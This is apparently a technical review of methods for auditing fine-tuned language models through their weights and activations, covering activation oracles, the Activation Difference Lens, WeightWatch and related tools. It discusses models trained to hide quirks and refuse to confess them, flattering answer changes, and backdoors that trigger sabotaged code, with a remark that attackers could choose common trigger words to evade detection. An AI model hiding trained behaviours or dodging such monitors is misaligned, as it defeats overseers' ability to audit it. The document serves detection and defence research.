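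To check whether a head turns countries into capitals, MAPS takes a list of pairs such as France and Paris. In Llama-3.1, it counts the head as doing this if the capital is among the 25 highest entries in the country's row for at least 15% of the pairs. Elhelo and Geva tested these results by running the models. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores from the weights had a correlation of 0.85 with what the heads actually wrote. In another test, disabling the heads that MAPS identified reduced accuracy on questions about capitals from 97% to 0%, while disabling random heads reduced it only to 95%.

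MAPS can also look for functions nobody listed in advance. It finds the tokens that a head affects most strongly, and GPT-4o then describes what the highest-scoring output words for those tokens have in common. This gave a description for 62% of the heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B. One head, for example, mapped a period of time to a longer one, such as day to month or month to year.

M treats the head's input as a plain token embedding, but a head in a middle layer receives vectors that already mix information from several tokens. This difference seems to matter for some functions. For naming a word's last letter, the correlation was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could attend to the whole prompt. M also doesn't show when a head will attend to a token. The tables that Huang and colleagues compute from query and key matrices do show this, but so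 far only for small transformers.

### A possible design

An interpreter of attention patterns could reuse most of the training data for activation oracles. The questions that Pan and colleagues wrote about planted instructions would have the same answers if the software recorded attention patterns instead of activations. The input is a manageable size if the interpreter receives only the last token's attention to each token in the text. For a 1,000-token text and Qwen3-8B, this is 1,000 vectors of 1,152 numbers, one number per attention head, and each vector fits into one token position.

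These vectors show which parts of the text each head attends to, but not what information it takes from them. Adding the size of the value vectors, or the words that MAPS associates with each head, might supply some of that information. For questions about causes, researchers could block attention to one passage at a time and use the change in the model's answer as the label. This would require many more runs per example, but it would test each passage's effect directly instead of assuming that a large share of attention means a large effect.

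## Reading a weight diff through the activations it causes

A weight reader may be unnecessary if a fine-tuned model's activations already show what the fine-tuning taught. An auditor who has the weights can run the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text and subtract the base model's activations from the fine-tuned model's. The difference is the effect of the weight diff on the activations for that text.

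### The case for activations

Running the fine-tuned model gives the products ΔW·h, which a weight reader would have to compute. Weight symmetries also don't matter, because equivalent adapters cause the same activations. A full-parameter diff is no harder than a rank-1 adapter, because the difference in activations is one vector per token in both cases.

Training data is also much easier to produce. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about 65 million tokens, and for most of the examples the label was the neighbouring text. A LoRAcle or a DIT adapter needs a separately trained model for each new label. Karvonen gives this as the main reason activation oracles generalise better than DIT adapters. He suggests that someone with a collection of labelled adapters might do better to train an existing activation oracle further on them.

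One experiment supports the emphasis on varied data. The researchers trained two oracles on 400,000 examples each. The first was trained only on classification tasks and questions about instructions, while text prediction made up 60% of the second's examples. The second did better on most tests, although its training data had far fewer questions with written answers. Introspection adapters and LoRAcles have since generalised much further than DIT, so training on labelled adapters can also work if there are enough different ones.

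### The Activation Difference Lens

The simplest version of this approach, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs no trained interpreter. Minder, Dumas and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*.

1. The software runs both models on 10,000 ordinary texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning.
2. At each of the first five tokens, it subtracts the base model's activation in the middle layer from the fine-tuned model's.
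3. It averages these differences over all the texts. Changes that depend on a particular text mostly cancel out, leaving five vectors that represent what the fine-tuning changed everywhere.
4. It converts each vector into words with Patchscopes and the logit lens.
5. It also adds a multiple of each vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers 20 everyday prompts. The multiple is the largest one that still leaves the answers coherent.

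One test model had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, the kind of subliminal learning that LoRAcles can also detect. The words for its difference vector included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". With the vector added, the model began a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist with "a cozy cat coffee".

The researchers tested 33 fine-tuned models, based on seven models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents, six had been trained on harmful advice, six played Taboo, and one was the cat lover. An agent built on GPT-5 tried to work out what each model had learned, and another model graded its answer from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 usually meant the agent had identified the general subject, and higher grades required details.

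| Information for the agent | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| ADL results only | 82% | 24% |
| ADL results and 5 prompts to both models | 91% | 30% |
| 50 prompts to both models, no ADL results | 39% | 1% |

Even without sending a single prompt, the agent with ADL results did far better than the agent with 50 prompts.

### Traces that are unusually easy to read

Minder and colleagues present this result partly as a warning, because they think the traces are a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking cakes, a model can reduce its loss by representing "cakes" all the time, even at the start of an unrelated text. To test this, they replaced the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the difference vector with the base model's values. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, but two of the three tested became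 better at predicting ordinary text.

Adding ordinary text to the fine-tuning data removed most of the trace. One ordinary document for every ten about the false facts weakened it substantially. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade never exceeded 2. Some models also learned the false facts less well, but this was a clear problem only for Llama 3.2 1B. Broad chat training left little or no detectable trace.

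The warning matters for weight readers too, since researchers test them mostly on narrow fine-tunes. A change that a model applies to every text probably takes up a large share of the weight diff. Sheshadri and colleagues found a similar pattern on AuditBench. For models trained on synthetic documents and then trained with SFT not to confess, tools that use the model's internals raised the investigator agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models trained on transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations, the rate stayed at about 34%.

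### What activation oracles found in fine-tuned models

Activation oracles can read either a fine-tuned model's activations or the difference between those activations and the base model's. In the Taboo test, Karvonen and colleagues' oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses a model's internals. In another test, the subject model followed encoded instructions in its prompt but had learned not to reveal them. The oracle recovered 59% of the instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier internals-based method, though some methods that only prompt the model did better.

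The clearest evidence that an oracle can report something learned in fine-tuning comes from models trained on facts about 100 invented people. The subject model received only a sentence like "My name is Maria Silva", and the oracle had to give her favourite food or sport. Oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with 5% for untrained copies. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 was right 35% of the time. The answer was not in the text, so it had to come from the changed weights by way of the activations.

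The researchers gave the oracle activation differences from models trained on harmful advice. The oracle had not been trained on activation differences, and it scored about 2 out of 5, the same as ADL. Half of these models' training data was ordinary chat, so training probably left weaker traces than in most of ADL's tests.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-7B and added a newer kind of interpreter, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). In an NLA, one model describes an activation in words and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, so training needs no labels. The last column is for an agent that could send up to five prompts to both models.

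| Fine-tuned on | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Prompts only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

ADL, which requires no training, had the highest average. The NLA's descriptions usually began by describing a text's style, such as that of a blog article, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing, so the agent often overlooked it.

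Blasi Núñez and colleagues also found that, for Taboo models, prompts about the game changed the activations roughly three to five times as much as neutral prompts did. Even so, the NLA could often name the secret word from activations recorded before the user's message began. A habit that is always active can therefore show up without a suitable prompt, but a behaviour that appears only on rare inputs may not. Karvonen concedes that an oracle will probably miss such a behaviour if the recorded activations contain no sign of it.

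An oracle also needs a base model without the behaviour. The forum post *Activation oracles significantly underperform* reports on oracles that started from models that already had a quirk, one involving Italian food and the other military submarines. These oracles rarely identified the quirk. Introspection adapters similarly seldom reported behaviours that the base model had before adapter training began.

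### Repeating nearby text

An activation oracle is trained largely to predict nearby words, so it may answer a question by recovering those words and paraphrasing them. Researchers call this text inversion. If a model is working on modular arithmetic and the oracle answers that the model is unsure about modular arithmetic, the answer may contain only information from the text.

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports three tests in which paraphrasing could not help. The released oracles for Qwen3 were at or near chance on all of them. A longer account, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gives the details for Qwen3-32B:

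- **Arithmetic:** The oracle had to predict the answer to a problem before the subject model wrote it. It kept giving the same few numbers, such as 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.
- **Flattery:** The subject model sometimes changed its answer to match the user's preference and then justified it without mentioning the user. Given the whole response, the oracle distinguished these cases from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.60. A simple classifier reached 0.77, but on the same examples it had trained on.
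- **Missing information:** The researchers recorded activations over the same words, such as "No, because it's a", after complete problems and after problems that lacked a necessary fact. The oracle gave the same verdict in 53 of 54 pairs and never identified what was missing.

In a separate check, 49.4% of the oracle's answers were vague or generic. The oracles did better on tasks closer to their training. For example, when the researchers pushed the subject model slightly towards talking like a pirate, the oracle detected this before it showed in the text.

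The flattery test had only 20 examples, and none of these tests used a fine-tuned model. They still show that an oracle can give informed-sounding answers while using little of the information that distinguishes an activation from the surrounding text. They don't invalidate the results on invented people, where the text contained only a name. Anthropic's blog post on activation oracles raises the related concern that an oracle might infer from several clues that a user is Irish, even though the subject model represented the clues but not that conclusion.

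Some of these problems look fixable. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that new training methods clearly improve results on a test that uses the same words in different contexts. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for ways to tell when an oracle is guessing. If the auditor can list the possible answers, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise, the most reliable method is to sample 20 answers and check how often they agree.

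### How a weight reader could make the same mistake

A weight reader can't paraphrase the subject model's text because it receives none, but it can guess by naming topics that are common in its own training data. The wrong-adapter control detects readers that only guess in this way.

That test does not expose a reader that identifies the subject of the fine-tuning and guesses the rest. Suppose one adapter was trained on good medical advice and another on bad medical advice. A LoRAcle that answers "medical advice" for both would pass if the wrong adapter was about basketball, even though it missed the dangerous difference between the two medical adapters. This could happen because a LoRAcle's input is the same for a weight change BA and its opposite, −BA. It might also explain why the LoRAcles tested so far failed to detect emergent misalignment.

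A stricter control would compare adapters trained on the same questions with opposite answers. Like the missing-information test for activation oracles, it would keep the subject the same and change only what the weight reader is supposed to detect.

### Watching activations along the diff's main directions

In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) use the weight diff to choose which directions to watch, then measure activations along those directions. Their method, WeightWatch, does not use a trained interpreter.

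1. In each layer, the software takes the diffs of the two matrices that write to the residual stream and computes their SVDs.
2. It keeps the 20 strongest output directions of each, which makes 40 per layer. LoRAcles also receive the strongest of these directions.
3. While the model processes ordinary conversations, the software calculates the cosine similarity between each token's activation and each direction, and records the highest and lowest values.
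4. If a new text produces a value outside the recorded range, the software flags the text and widens the range.

Suppose the similarity along one direction has always been between −0.10 and 0.15. A trigger that activates the fine-tuned behaviour might push it to 0.60, and the software would flag the text even though nobody knew the trigger.

False alarms become rarer as the software processes more text. If n ordinary texts arrive in random order, the last one has a 1/n chance of setting a new high along a given direction and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so keeping this limit below 1% takes about 256,000 texts. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual text may set new highs or lows along several directions at once.

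Zhong and Raghunathan tested models that refuse harmful requests unless a trigger is present.

| Fine-tuning method | Kinds of trigger | Triggered conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 5 | 100% for four, 67% for one |
| Full-parameter | 3 | 100%, 100% and 93% |
| Reinforcement learning with poisoned feedback | 1 | 99.8% |

The false-positive rate was below 1% in every case. The paper's summary reports 93% to 100%, which omits the LoRA model's 67%. The researchers attribute that result to two trigger words, "2024" and "OpenAI", that also appeared in the ordinary conversations and had already widened the recorded ranges. With other trigger words, the method did much better.

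The method seems to work because it uses directions from the weights. On the five models with poisoned feedback, WeightWatch caught 98.7% to 100% of triggered prompts. A monitor that measured only how much the two models' activations differed, with a false-positive rate of 2%, caught over 96% on two of the models but 52%, 20% and 12% on the others. In another experiment, the researchers looked for the main directions in the activations without using the weights. These directions separated triggered prompts from normal ones when the data contained 313 triggered prompts but not when it contained 10.

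They also used the method to find what ordinary fine-tuning had changed. They ran a million conversations through three popular chat models, and GPT-5.1 described what the texts with the most extreme values along each direction had in common. Qwen 2.5 7B had 26 directions related to emojis, while Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 7B had one or two. In a later test of 50 prompts, Qwen used emojis in half of its answers, OLMo in 26% and Llama in 6%. The method turns a full-parameter diff into a description in words, but the description covers only behaviours that the conversations bring out.

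The method can also run without a base model by taking directions from the weights themselves. Detection was then perfect on some models and close to random on others.

### Running only the strongest part of a diff

Another mixed method changes the model before running it. *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* proposes reducing each matrix's diff to its strongest pair of directions, adding this rank-1 version to the base model, and asking the resulting model about its quirks. The idea is that the strongest pair might contain the hidden behaviour, while the weaker pairs contain the effects of training the model not to confess it.

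GPT-5 read the answers to 15 questions and made ten guesses about each AuditBench model. At least one guess was right in 85% to 98% of cases for models trained on documents, but only 18% to 38% for models trained on transcripts. Scaffolded text completion reached 83% to 87% on the document-trained models in Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, but the results are only roughly comparable because their investigator was the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

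AuditBench may be an easy case for this method. Sheshadri and colleagues trained one adapter for the hidden behaviour and another against confessing it, then added the two together, which could make them easier to separate. On a model with 52 hidden biases, the rank-1 version of the method revealed none and the rank-3 version revealed three.

### A direction for a trait

Researchers can also monitor a diff for a trait they already have in mind, using only arithmetic on weights. They fine-tune one copy of a model on answers that show the trait, such as malice, and another on answers that show the opposite. If the resulting weights are θ₊ and θ₋, the trait's direction is

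w = θ₊ − θ₋.

The subtraction cancels most of what the two copies share, such as the format of the answers. If a new fine-tune of the same model has weight diff τ, the cosine similarity between τ and w measures how far the fine-tuning moved the model towards the trait.

In tests, this number separated fine-tunes on data that causes emergent misalignment from harmless fine-tunes, with a few exceptions. Unlike activation oracles, the method doesn't require finding a prompt that makes the model misbehave. But an auditor needs a separate direction for each trait, and a single similarity score gives little information about what the model will do. The method would also miss misalignment that comes from a model's reasoning about a situation rather than from a trait that training has strengthened.

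### A backdoor with an unknown trigger

The differences between these routes matter most when a model writes sabotaged code only if a request mentions a certain company, and the auditor doesn't know which company or even that there is a backdoor. No benchmark compares all the methods on this case, so the table combines results from different models and triggers.

| Method | Before anyone uses the trigger | When someone uses it |
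|---|---|---|
| ADL or an activation oracle | Will probably miss the backdoor | May describe it, if someone records the activations |
| Singular-value detectors | Can flag the adapter, without naming the trigger | Not needed |
| DIT adapter | Can name the behaviour, but named none of 500 triggers | Not needed |
| LoRAcle | Named the trigger at least once for 12 of 20 models | Not needed |
| WeightWatch | Cannot detect the backdoor | Flagged 93% to 100% of uses in most tests |

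The first row is a prediction, since none of ADL's 33 test models had a backdoor of this kind. DIT's success without the trigger suggests that traces of a backdoor might also appear in the activations on ordinary text. The LoRAcle result covers only semantic triggers.

WeightWatch can stop an attack as it happens, but it gives no warning before the model goes into use. For most of the triggers, it flagged nearly all prompts before the model began its answer. The flagged prompt also contains the trigger, which gives the auditor something to test. The result for "OpenAI" suggests that an attacker could make detection harder by choosing a company that customers mention every day. But the backdoor would then activate often, so ordinary testing would be more likely to find it.
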